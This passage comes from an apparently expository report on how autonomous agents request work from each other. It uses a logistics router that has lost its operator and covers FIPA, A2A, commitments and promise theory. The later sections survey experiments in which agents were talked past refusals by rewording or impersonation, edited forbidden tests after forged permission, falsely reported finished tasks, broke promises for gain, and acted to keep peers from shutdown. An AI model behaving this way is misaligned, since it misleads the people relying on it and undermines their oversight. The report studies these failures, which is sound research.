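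preconditions: FP(*a*)[P\R] ∧ B<sub>P</sub> Agent(R, *a*) ∧ ¬B<sub>P</sub> I<sub>R</sub> Done(*a*)

rational effect: Done(*a*)

B stands for "believes" and I for "intends". In words, P may send the request if three things are true:

1. P meets any preconditions of the action that concern P's own beliefs and intentions.
2. P believes that R is the agent that would perform the action.
3. P doesn't already believe that R intends to perform it.

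An annex to the specification makes the last condition stricter by requiring P to believe that R does *not* have the action as a lasting goal. If P isn't sure whether R still plans to handle an order from last week, the main definition lets P ask R to handle it, but the annex requires P to find out R's plans first. FIPA describes the annex as adding nothing new, so the difference looks like an oversight.

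The rational effect of P's request is that R has booked the lorry, but FIPA states that a sender "cannot assume that the rational effect will necessarily result" from its messages. In its example, Harry asks Sally whether it is raining. He can assume that she knows what he wants, but not that she will tell him, because "she is independent, and may, for example, be busy elsewhere." Sally is independent only in the sense that Harry doesn't control her. R was already independent of P in this way while the logistics company was running it, so P's requests have never obliged R to act.

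FIPA lets R conclude from the request that P intends the booking to happen, but it doesn't require R to be able to do more than that. The only message type that every compliant agent must support is "not understood", so an agent could meet the standard without being able to accept a request.

### The FIPA request protocol

A separate standard by FIPA (2002), the *Request Interaction Protocol Specification*, sets out the order of the messages:

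1. P sends the request with an identifier for the conversation, which both agents repeat in every later message.
2. R decides whether to accept. If it doesn't, it sends "refuse" and the exchange ends.
3. If R accepts, it sends "agree". It may skip this message if, for example, the job is very quick.
4. R must then report the outcome. It sends "failure" if its attempt failed, "inform-done" if it succeeded, or "inform-result" if it succeeded and has something to return, such as a booking number.

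The "must" in step 4 applies to agents that follow the protocol. If R ignores the rule, nothing in the protocol makes R reply.

By definition, these replies also give P less assurance than their names suggest. By sending "agree", R tells P that it intends to do the job, perhaps once some condition is true. FIPA defines "agree" as a kind of "inform" message, so formally R is reporting its intention as it would report any other fact. Whether P believes the report depends on how far P trusts R.

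"Refuse" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. R uses it to tell P that the action isn't feasible, and why. FIPA's examples are an agent that lacks information, a requester that lacks the necessary permission, and an account without enough money in it. Under a strict reading, an agent can't use "refuse" to say that it could do the job but would rather not, though an agent that chooses its own work might often need to say so.

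"Failure" means R tried and didn't succeed. If R agrees to book the lorry and then changes its mind before trying, the protocol has no accurate message for it to send. FIPA handles this better in "request-when", a message that asks for an action as soon as some condition becomes true. An agent that accepted such a request but can no longer honour it should send a "refuse".

P can withdraw its request with "cancel", which only tells R that P no longer wants the booking. To tell R to stop, P would have to make another request, and FIPA points out that R would be free to ignore that one too.

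Either agent can also reply "not understood" at any point, which FIPA says may end the whole exchange and void any commitments made during it. R could therefore get out of an order it had accepted by falsely claiming not to understand P's next message.

### The A2A task life cycle

In A2A, the agent that receives a request usually creates a task, and the requesting agent follows the task's state. Unlike FIPA, A2A doesn't define a message by what the sender believes or intends. Ghumare counts nine task states, one of which is only a technical placeholder. The table compares the other eight, as Google Cloud defines them, with FIPA's messages.

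| A2A state | What it means | Nearest message in FIPA's request protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has received and acknowledged the task | None |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | Agree, in part |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | None |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs the client to authenticate | None |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | Inform-done or inform-result |
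| Failed | The task finished with an error | Failure |
| Cancelled | Somebody cancelled the task before it was complete | The reply to a cancel message |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to perform the task | Refuse |

The last four states are final. If P sends another message to a task in one of them, P gets an error and has to start a new task to ask again.

No A2A state means "I will do this". "Submitted" confirms only that the request arrived, and "working" describes what R is doing now. R may still reject a task after starting it. If P wants R's acceptance, P has to ask for it in words and look for the answer in R's text.

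On the other hand, A2A's "rejected" allows a more honest answer than FIPA's "refuse", since it covers an agent that is able but unwilling. It also lets R accurately report a change of mind.

P may not see most of these states. Ghumare explains that by default, the call that sends a request doesn't return until the task has finished or R needs something from P. If R starts work and then stops responding, P waits until the connection times out. P can ask for an immediate reply instead and check the task later. R may also answer a simple request with an ordinary message, without creating a task. If that message was "I'll look into it", P would have no task to check.

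### One request through both systems

The next table follows P's request for a refrigerated lorry. R can no longer spend the company's money, so it needs a login to the retailer's own account with the carrier.

| Point in the exchange | Under FIPA | Under A2A | How R can decline or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | No reply yet | Submitted | Ignore it, or reply that it didn't understand |
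| R decides | Refuse or agree | Rejected or working | Turn the job down |
| R needs to know the cargo's temperature | R asks in a separate query | Input required | Drop the job instead of asking, or after P answers |
| R needs the login | R agrees on condition that P supplies it | Authorisation required | Do nothing until P supplies it |
| R changes its mind before booking | No accurate message | Rejected | Stop, with or without telling P |
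| R tries, but every lorry is taken | Failure | Failed | Report the failure and not try again |
| P no longer needs the lorry | Cancel, then inform-done or failure | Cancelled, if R complies | Report that it couldn't cancel |
| R books the lorry | Inform-result | Completed | Nothing left to decline |

R can decline or stop at any point before it makes the booking, so P's risk grows as the exchange goes on. If R refuses on 6 March, P has four days to find another lorry, but if R changes its mind on the evening of 9 March, P may not have time to find one. The task's state will be "rejected" in both cases.

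P can reduce this risk by setting a deadline. A FIPA message can include a time by which the sender wants a reply. The A2A request that Google Cloud describes has no such field, so P would have to put the deadline in the text or in the free-form data sent with it. P could write, "Confirm the booking by noon on 7 March, or I will use another router." R could still ignore the deadline, but P would know when to stop waiting.

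### Beliefs or public commitments

FIPA's definitions use mental-state semantics, which explains a message by what its sender believes and intends. In *Agent Communication Languages* (1998), Singh called for a shift from the internal states of individual agents to the social relations between them. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), he argued that mental-state definitions don't suit most applications, because nobody can determine in a uniform way what independently built agents believe and intend.

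Chopra and Singh illustrate the objection with a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday. When it doesn't arrive, the customer can't tell whether the merchant was sincere but mistaken, was lying, or was unsure and said "Wednesday" to close the deal. To find out, the customer would have to audit the merchant's databases. Even proof of sincerity wouldn't help much, since the shipment would still be missing.

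The same is true of R's "agree". If no lorry comes on 10 March, P can't show that R broke FIPA's rules, because R may really have intended to book one when it sent the message. FIPA accepts that it hasn't worked out how to test whether an agent conforms to its definitions.

According to Chopra and Singh, mental-state approaches grew partly out of tools that helped people search a database or book a train ticket. Such a tool could safely assume that its user was cooperative, because nobody gains by misleading a booking system about where they want to go. KQML, an agent language that came before FIPA's, went further by having an agent add the contents of any "tell" message it received to its own beliefs. This works if one team builds all the agents, but it would be reckless for P to treat R's messages this way.

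Chopra and Singh say that FIPA's formal definitions give "a veneer of rigor" and that nobody uses them in practice. They advocate the rival approach, so this may be a little harsh. They do consider FIPA's message protocols useful, and they accept that beliefs and intentions are suitable concepts for designing a single agent. R could sensibly use FIPA's preconditions to decide which message to send, but P can't use them to judge whether R has kept its word, because for that it needs something both agents can see.

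Singh instead defines messages by the commitments they create. As he explains in a retrospective, earlier AI research used "commitment" to mean an agent's attachment to a belief or a course of action. In his own work, one agent owes a commitment to another. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, describes a practical commitment as an agent's obligation to another agent to bring about some condition.

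### The life of a commitment

Researchers write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. Suppose R replies to P, "If you send me the login, I will book the lorry." This creates

C(R, P, P sends the login, R books the lorry)

Chopra and Singh describe what can happen to a commitment after that. The table applies their operations to this one.

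| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins | R offers to book the lorry if P sends the login |
| Detach | Whoever makes the antecedent true | The debtor now owes the consequent unconditionally | P sends the login |
| Discharge | Usually the debtor | The commitment ends because the consequent is true | R books the lorry |
| Cancel | Debtor | The commitment ends without the consequent | R tells P that it won't book |
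| Release | Creditor | The debtor no longer owes anything | P tells R not to bother |
| Delegate | Debtor | Another agent becomes the debtor | R passes the job to a second router |
| Assign | Creditor | Another agent becomes the creditor | P transfers the booking to another retailer's agent |

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* treats a commitment as violated if the debtor cancels it after the creditor has met its condition. If the debtor cancels before then, the commitment ends without a violation. R can therefore withdraw its offer without fault until P sends the login. A2A doesn't make this distinction, and the task would be "rejected" in both cases.

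In his lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2019) notes that in his work the original debtor, here R, remains ultimately responsible after delegating. If the second router failed, P could go back to R, provided R was still running.

Only the debtor can create a commitment. Chopra and Singh call it a design error for an agent to send a message that names another agent as the debtor, because this ignores the other agent's autonomy. In their example, a bookseller called EBook tells a customer that a different seller, BookWorld, will supply a book, but this doesn't commit BookWorld to supplying it. For the same reason, P can't commit R to anything by sending a request, however firmly P words it.

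A request can still oblige R to act if R has already committed to acting on such requests. Chopra and Singh suggest that BookWorld could have a standing commitment to take on work that EBook passes to it. R could likewise commit to assigning a carrier to any order that P sends before 8 a.m. P's request would then be the antecedent of R's commitment, and sending it would make the commitment unconditional.

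Whether R has done this depends on how other agents read its announcement. R listed "carrier assignments, up to 200 orders a day" among the requests it will consider. Chopra and Singh point out that a shop's price quote is normally an offer to sell, whereas a stock quote only gives the price of the last trade. R's wording is closer to a stock quote, since an agent that will "consider" a request hasn't agreed to it. If R wants P to rely on the service, it should say plainly that it commits to take these orders and until when.

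### Why a commitment does not cause delivery

Once both agents have a record of the commitment, P can check it against events. *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* argues that whether a commitment holds depends on what happens in the world, not on what is in any agent's mind. If the carrier has no booking for order 118, R hasn't discharged its commitment, whatever it intended. The check works best if the commitment includes a date, because otherwise R could always claim it would book the lorry later.

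But while a record lets P recognise a broken commitment, it doesn't make R keep one. Chopra and Singh accept that nobody knows in advance whether a party will fulfil its commitments, and suggest adding a second commitment to compensate the creditor if the first is broken. In their example, a merchant that doesn't deliver owes the customer a discount on the next purchase. The merchant could break that commitment too, so the creditor eventually has to turn to an outside party, such as a court or a marketplace that can suspend the merchant's account. R has no legal standing and deals with P directly, so P would need some other sanction.

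Commitments are therefore better than mental states for settling what R owes P, but neither can tell P whether the lorry will come.

### Promise theory

Promise theory, which the computer scientist Mark Burgess developed from work on managing large numbers of computers, starts from a similar view of autonomy. An agent can make promises only about its own behaviour, so a request or order is at most an attempt to get another agent to act. Cooperation happens when one agent promises to provide something and another promises to use it.

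This is stricter than the commitment approach. R could commit to P that a lorry will collect order 118 on 10 March, and would be in breach if the lorry broke down. Under promise theory, R can't promise this, because the carrier controls the lorry. The plan for order 118 becomes a set of separate promises:

- P promises R to send the login.
- R promises P to book a lorry and to report any problem.
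- The carrier promises to send a refrigerated lorry on 10 March.
- The warehouse promises to have the goods ready.

The list shows P who could let it down, what to check with each of them, and what it can honestly tell the warehouse. P can promise to ask R to book the lorry, and to find another router if R hasn't confirmed by noon on 7 March, but it can't promise that R will make the booking.

Commitments have an advantage for customers, who usually care more about the outcome than about who controls each step. If the lorry never arrives, it doesn't help the retailer that R kept its own promise. When the logistics company was running, it could take responsibility for the whole outcome and pay compensation if any part failed. Nobody does that now, so P has to look at each promise separately.

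In promise theory, each agent also judges for itself whether another has kept a promise, and agents may disagree. A promise gives P information about what R is likely to do, but R still needs a reason to do it.

### Why R might do what P asks

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who study social behaviour in people and software, use the term "goal adoption" for when one agent comes to want something because another agent wants it. Their work suggests four reasons an agent might do this: benevolence, exchange, a shared goal and a norm.

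Before 3 March, R had a simpler reason, which was that the company told it to handle P's orders. Nobody will issue new instructions, but the old ones may still be in R's settings, and R may keep following them. If one of them is "process every order from the retailer", R may treat P's request on 6 March exactly as it treated one in February. P shouldn't rely on this for long, because R's behaviour may gradually change.

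**Benevolence** means that R helps P for P's sake and wants nothing in return. This reason doesn't depend on a principal, so it could survive the dissolution. R might be benevolent if its developers trained the underlying model to help whoever writes to it. But an agent that helps everybody may also help somebody who asks it to give P's lorry to another customer.

**Exchange** means that R helps because P offers something R wants. In the past the retailer paid the company, and R got nothing directly. P could now offer to pay for R's computing, but this would matter to R only if it wanted to keep running after its prepaid credit runs out and had an account that could receive the payment. Exchange also makes R's help easier to predict, at least if P pays afterwards, because P knows what R would lose by not delivering.

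**A shared goal** means that both agents want the same result and depend on each other to get it. R says its current goal is to assign the cheapest reliable carrier. If that is accurate, each of P's orders gives R a chance to pursue its goal, and the request for a lorry for order 118 fits that goal well. A shared goal gives R a reason to help only with requests that serve it. R would have no such reason to help P write a sales report, and it might resist booking a more expensive carrier that P preferred.

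**A norm** is a rule R accepts about how agents in its position should act, and R helps because the rule says they should help. For example, R may accept that an agent should finish work it has agreed to do. This norm would cover the orders R accepted by 5 March, but not order 118, unless R also accepts a norm of taking reasonable new requests. Losing a principal doesn't cancel a norm that R has accepted for itself, but it does remove the company's penalties for breaking one, so R's compliance now depends more on its own design and on what its peers do.

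All four reasons could therefore remain, but P can't tell from R's "agree" which of them R has, if any. P can frame its request so that several would apply, for example by explaining that order 118 needs the cheapest reliable refrigerated lorry, offering computing credit once the booking is confirmed, and asking R to commit to a date. If R accepts only after P mentions the credit, P has some evidence that exchange matters to R, and should expect R's help to stop when the payments do.

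## How language-model agents respond to requests from other agents

P has asked R to book a refrigerated lorry for order 118. R might refuse, or it might agree and then not book one. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the second is the greater risk with ordinary requests. Agents built on language models accept most requests that look harmless, but whether they do what they agreed to depends heavily on the model and the situation.

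### Whom agents obeyed in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides the most realistic evidence on whether agents accept requests. In February 2026 the team ran six agents continuously on separate servers, with lasting memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Each agent had an owner, and four used the model Kimi K2.5 while two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers made requests of the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

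Most of the requests came from people with no authority over the agent, and P has no authority over R either. The agents did most of what these people asked if it didn't look harmful, even when it was of no use to the owner. They listed and transferred files, ran commands and looked things up online. One researcher claimed to be running out of time and asked an agent called Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash sent a file covering 124 emails, and later the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher.

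The agents refused requests that looked harmful. Ash wouldn't send an email with a forged sender address, even after the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Another agent, Jarvis, wouldn't edit stored emails directly. But the refusals depended more on how a request looked than on what it would do. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number that was in one of its owner's emails, then disclosed the whole email with the number still in it.

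Rewording could also overcome a refusal. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for a chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added instructions, such as one to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but eventually followed all the refused instructions after the researcher rewrote them. If R behaves like Ash, it could change its mind after either refusing or agreeing. P might get R to accept an order it had refused by explaining the order better, and somebody else might persuade R to give P's lorry away.

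When a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner in a channel where the two had already talked, Ash noticed that the account number was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no earlier conversation to compare against, so it accepted the same false name, deleted its own memory files on request and handed over administrative access.

Few requests came from other agents. In the clearest case, a researcher asked the agent Doug to teach another agent, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's command failed on Mira's server because the website blocked it. Mira reported the error, tried another address that Doug suggested, and got the paper. The two were less careful when they received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both rejected the story,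 but they checked it by messaging that same account, and each treated the other's agreement as further confirmation.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often, so they give no rates. They also encouraged the researchers to look for weaknesses, which P would have no reason to do.

### Requests from people and requests from agents

Researchers reported in July 2025 that some models carried out harmful requests from peer agents after refusing the same requests from users. If this pattern held generally, R might do things for P that it would refuse to do for P's retailer.

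Newer models sometimes show the opposite tendency. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models as assistants to a team of office workers. In a typical episode, the assistant promises a colleague, Alice, to book a room once an agenda is final. Someone else then tells the assistant not to book it. Each model went through 1,080 episodes, which varied in who spoke, how they worded the instruction and whether the operator had written a rule about who may cancel a request.

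Without such a rule, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after a human colleague directly told it to. When a bot sent the same message, it checked with Alice in 97% of runs. For four of the six models, whether the speaker was a person or a bot mattered more than whether the speaker outranked Alice.

The two results are compatible, because one concerns harmful requests and the other concerns cancelling somebody else's booking. But they show that P can't assume a fixed rule, such as "agents trust other agents more than people". A model like GPT-6.1 Sol would probably check before letting another company's agent cancel order 118, which helps P. A human employee of that company might find it easier to get the order cancelled.

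### Following a peer's example

Peers also influence an agent through what they do and report. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each agent had to fix a real bug in a program, but one of the tests contradicted the correct behaviour. The agent could pass that test only by editing it, which its instructions forbade.

There were seven such tasks. In some episodes, the agent read that another agent had edited the test. In others, it read a forged message in which a principal permitted the edit. The table totals the episodes across all three models and all three combinations of instructions and tools that Zhang used.

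| What the agent read | Episodes | Episodes with a forbidden edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about peers or permission | 46 | 0 |
| A peer edited the test, without penalty | 53 | 0 |
| A peer edited the test, and the edit was reversed as a violation | 51 | 0 |
| A principal permits the edit (forged) | 52 | 3 |

A peer's bad example led to no forbidden edits in 104 episodes. In most of them, the instructions included a sentence against ever treating a peer's behaviour as permission, which makes the result weaker evidence. But no agent followed the peer in the 30 episodes without that sentence either. Even if all 104 episodes were alike, seeing no forbidden edits would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

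Giving agents false permission worked slightly better than setting an example. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the three edits, both when it had general-purpose tools that made editing easy. Gemini made the third and reversed it on its next turn.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined an attack their peers were already carrying out. Zhang's experiment gave agents only a sentence or two about a single stranger, so it can't show what they would do if most of the agents around them were already breaking a rule.

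### Checking what peers say

In 42 runs, Zhang also put agents into teams of three that shared the program and a message board. The agents wrote everything on the board except a short welcome. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others typically opened the relevant file and checked the diagnosis before agreeing or changing their approach. In one run, Sol reported the contradictory test with its line number. Fable confirmed it, told the others to leave the test alone, and reported the problem to a human. Gemini checked again before finishing.

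Zhang describes this pattern without counting how often it occurred. Mixing models on a team seemed to help. Mixed teams identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sols. But no agent on the board argued for editing the test, so the runs don't show how the others would have responded to an agent that did.

Agents also try to hold each other to rules. Across the 42 runs, they posted 22 messages telling their peers what not to do. Such policing can go wrong, as it did outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. A researcher had invented a password, told it to Ash in confidence and asked Ash to delete the email. Ash wiped its own email program to protect the secret and posted on Moltbook about having done so. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for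 stealing the password. The accusation spread far enough that people outside the laboratory mentioned it to the researchers.

This is a single anecdote, but the same thing could happen to R. Someone could easily add an agent that announces it has no operator to a list, and R has no company to dispute the entry. Other agents may also help R without being asked. An April 2026 study of "peer-preservation" found that models sometimes acted to keep another model from being shut down.

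### Small models that followed wrong peers

Not all agents check carefully. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, to answer maths or coding questions after reading the answers of two peers and a record of five earlier rounds. During training, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers then gave the models questions on which both peers were wrong.

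The table gives the percentage of questions the trained models answered correctly. In some versions the models saw only their peers' answers, and in others they also saw the reasoning.

| Model and questions | No peers | Answers only, one peer right | Answers only, both wrong | With reasoning, one peer right | With reasoning, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 64.9 | 73.0 | 5.4 | 86.5 | 48.7 |
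| Llama, maths | 37.8 | 43.2 | 13.5 | 86.5 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, coding | 63.5 | 75.7 | 12.2 | 86.5 | 32.4 |
| Llama, coding | 43.2 | 59.5 | 5.4 | 83.8 | 20.3 |

Both models did worse with two wrong peers than they would have alone, and far worse when they saw only the peers' answers. They also did not use the record of earlier rounds. When the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right, accuracy changed by at most 11 percentage points. If the models had been relying on the record, accuracy should have fallen sharply.

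Zhou and colleagues had untrained versions of the models judge the peers from the record alone, before seeing the new question. On coding questions with answers only, judging the peers first raised the accuracy of both models by about 26 points.

The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the models had learned to copy a peer during training. Copying was a good strategy there, since one of the two was always right. The peers also supplied answers but made no requests. All the percentages are consistent with test sets of 37 maths and 74 coding questions, so the samples may have been small.

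### Why the results differ

Zhang's agents checked their peers' claims, Zhou and colleagues' agents accepted wrong answers, and Ash gave emails to anyone with a plausible story. The models come from different generations, which must explain part of the difference. Zhang used some of the strongest models of 2026, whereas a model with three billion parameters often can't solve the problem itself and so has little basis for rejecting a peer's answer.

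A more capable model can be easier to influence. Wei and colleagues compared two models of one family, Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.8-27B. Both sometimes dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Not counting those cases, someone with no right to cancel a promise got the smaller model to drop it in 9% of runs and the larger one in 33%. The larger model kept better track of what people told it, which made it more likely to act on these unauthorized cancellations.

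Another difference is that Zhang's agents had explicit instructions not to edit the test, so they could recognise the edit as a violation. Ash and the other agents granted requests that broke no rule they had been given. A booking for order 118 would look equally harmless to R, but so would a stranger's request for the list of P's collection times.

The ability to check what it is told probably matters most for R and P, because agents' results varied with this ability even within single experiments. Ash rejected a false name when it could compare account numbers but accepted it when it couldn't. The small models resisted wrong peers better when they could read the peers' reasoning. None of these experiments varied model, stakes and checking independently, so how much each contributes is unknown. Still, P can make checking easy with little effort by signing the request and including the retailer's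 order number, which R can compare with earlier orders.

### When agents agree and then do something else

An agent that accepts a request may wrongly report that it has carried it out. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent, Ash, that told a researcher it had deleted a secret email. Ash's owner could still see the email in the mailbox, because Ash had only wiped the email program on its own server.

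Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such failures between agents in *CooperBench*. They gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. In each, the agents added two overlapping features to the same software. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message its partner, but couldn't see the partner's code. The researchers then merged the two versions and ran tests.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that did both jobs. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashes between their edits but made no significant difference to success. The models are from 2025, so these success rates are probably out of date.

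Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out what went wrong. In 42% the main cause was that an agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing, and in 26% it was poor communication. In the remaining 32%, or 16 runs, an agent hadn't done what it had promised. In one of these, the agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file and later reported that it had, but the merged program contained no such check. The 32% is a share of failed runs, and the number of promises that agents kept is unknown.

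Successful pairs promised specific things, such as which lines each agent would edit, and both agents confirmed the division of work. The agents' edits clashed in 29.4% of runs when the first message contained a plan, and in 51.5% when it didn't. R and P could also make specific promises and confirm them. "I'll book a refrigerated lorry for 2 p.m. on 10 March and send you the booking number" is easier to check than "I'll handle order 118".

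The broken promises in CooperBench were probably not strategic, because neither agent in a pair stood to gain from misleading the other. But the review doesn't show whether the agents couldn't do the work or lost track of it. Other experiments isolate inability, forgetting and strategy, but they count different things, so their rates can't be added together.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to, because it runs only when somebody writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or set-up can carry out. They sent 293 requests for things such as reminders and callbacks to four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

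When the models had no tools and no information about how they ran, 45.9% of their responses failed. In 37.2% of responses, the model made a promise it couldn't keep, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its responses, mostly because it told users plainly that it couldn't do what they asked.

GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses, including its own. Human reviewers found that it sometimes labelled an honest reply as an empty promise. Even if every such disagreement were counted in the models' favour, the small models' failure rate would still be at least 31.5%.

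Tang and colleagues also told the small models that they couldn't act between messages, which reduced the failure rate to 25.0%. Giving them a scheduling tool reduced it to 14.8% but introduced a new kind of failure, in which the model promised to send a reminder and never used the tool. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed the tool, and with 1.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

The promises in this experiment were made to human users and covered small favours, but the test also applies to R. Suppose R says it will confirm the lorry on 9 March. If R runs only when orders arrive and P sends none that morning, nothing will start it. P should therefore ask what will trigger the confirmation and whether R has access to the carrier's booking system, because R needs both to keep its promise, whatever it intends.

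### Promises an agent forgets

An agent may lose track of a promise it is able to keep. Wei and colleagues measured this with episodes in which an assistant promised to act once some condition held, and nobody cancelled anything. Other messages arrived, and one or twenty steps later a message announced that the condition held. The table shows how often each model failed to act when the operator had written no rule about cancellations.

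| Model | Promises dropped |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% |

Each figure comes from 36 runs, and some of the figures overstate forgetting. In one of the six types of task, the assistant was asked to post an announcement but wasn't given the text, and three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, asked for the text instead of posting. That task accounts for six runs per model, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed exactly six, so it may not have forgotten anything.

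Agents can forget cancellations as well as promises. After Alice herself had cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the message and then booked the room anyway in 69% of runs. If R did this, P's retailer could have to pay for a lorry that P had told R not to book.

When Wei and colleagues had five models keep and update a written list of their own commitments, four stopped acting on cancelled promises. For GPT-6 Luna, adding the list to a written rule about who may cancel a promise raised the share of fully correct responses from 49% to 83%.

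The researchers wrote the assistant's promises and inserted them into the conversation, so a model might keep better track of promises it makes itself. P doesn't need to know whether it does, because it can remind R on 9 March and ask for the booking number in one message.

### Promises an agent breaks because it pays

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games where players announce a move and then choose one in private. In one game, the volunteer's dilemma, anyone who volunteers gets nothing, and anyone who doesn't gets $1 if at least one other player volunteers. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. A player who has promised to volunteer can gain $1 by backing out, as long as somebody else keeps the same promise.

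Across all the games, with groups of three to five players, the models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of scenarios on average. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2%. Models that could gain by breaking their promise did so 72.9% of the time when it wouldn't hurt the group, but only 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

The design pushes these numbers up, because the researchers assigned each model an announcement, falsely told the model that it had made it, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. Another model then read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises and found that most models seldom acknowledged that they were breaking one. They seem to have worked out the most profitable move and ignored the announcement. Asking such an agent whether it planned to keep its word would not help P much.

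In a companion experiment, the models wrote their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play the same games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions. Before each round, every agent wrote a private plan. When all five agents used the same model, the rate of broken promises varied enormously from game to game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
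|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the reward depends on the least effort anyone makes | 96.7%, when diners split a restaurant bill |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when the reward depends on the least effort anyone makes | 61.9%, in the volunteer's dilemma |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when players fish from a lake that can collapse | 98.6%, when players choose whether to visit a bar that may be crowded |

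Each rate covers 1,000 decisions. The models' honesty varied with the game, so P would learn little about R from a general reputation for honesty that R's model had earned elsewhere. People's honesty does too, as it did among Charness's students.

In the games with the most broken promises, agents that broke a promise had stated the deviation beforehand in their private plan more than 90% of the time. This seems to conflict with the finding that models seldom acknowledge breaking a promise. The procedure may explain the difference, since each agent in the repeated games had to write down both its intended move and its intended announcement, which made a gap between them hard to miss. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what produces the behaviour.

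Breaking a promise wasn't always selfish. In the restaurant game, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which left every diner better off. GPT agents did the opposite, and all ended up worse off. P couldn't rely on either group's announcements to predict what they would order.

Agents sometimes kept more of their promises when a game was repeated. In the restaurant game, Claude agents broke every promise in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT agents broke at least 90% in all ten rounds. In the volunteer's dilemma, their rate of broken promises rose from 10% to more than 30% as they saw that others would volunteer. P and R deal with each other every day, so R has a chance to learn that being reliable benefits it, but P can't count on that.

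When Shi and colleagues put different models in one group, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. R and P may well run on different models, so P should not assume that they both mean the same thing by "I will".

How far the game results apply to order 118 depends on what R would gain by not booking the lorry. If R would gain nothing, the more likely problems are that it can't book the lorry or forgets to. If a carrier pays R a commission to send its refrigerated lorries elsewhere, P's situation is much closer to the restaurant game.

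### What transfers to R

Nearly all these agents had a principal, or at least an operator who set their task and could stop them. The experiments therefore measure how particular models tend to behave in particular set-ups. None compares the same agent with and without a principal.

R runs on the same model as it did before 3 March, so its tendencies should carry over at first. But several of the experiments went well partly because of the agent's principal. In one, a researcher got Ash to respond as if it felt responsible for a breach of privacy, and pressed it until it agreed to leave the chat server. Ash's owner then told it that the server was Ash's own and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Nobody could step in like this for R if another agent pressured it into dropping P's orders.

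Claude Fable 5.1 reported the impossible task to a human in all 53 episodes where its instructions left the ending open. R has no one to report to, so it might stop, carry on or ask P. Zhang's results don't show which it would do. In the office experiment, a one-paragraph rule from the operator cut the rate at which GPT-6.1 Sol dropped promises on the wrong person's word from 28% to 1%. R may still have such a rule in its settings, but if it doesn't, nobody will add one now.

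R is also an easier target for false claims of authority. An agent with an owner can check such a claim with that owner, as Doug and Mira tried to do. If someone claims to have bought the logistics company's assets and to be in charge of R now, R has no previous principal who can deny the claim.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could run two copies of an agent, remove one copy's principal, and have a peer send both the same requests. Until someone does this, the most reasonable assumption for P is that R will keep treating requests much as it did for the company, but with nobody to step in when it makes a mistake.

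## Estimating whether a request will be carried out

P wants to know how likely it is that a refrigerated lorry will collect order 118 on 10 March. R has to accept the request and then deliver, so

probability of compliance = probability of acceptance × probability of delivery, given acceptance

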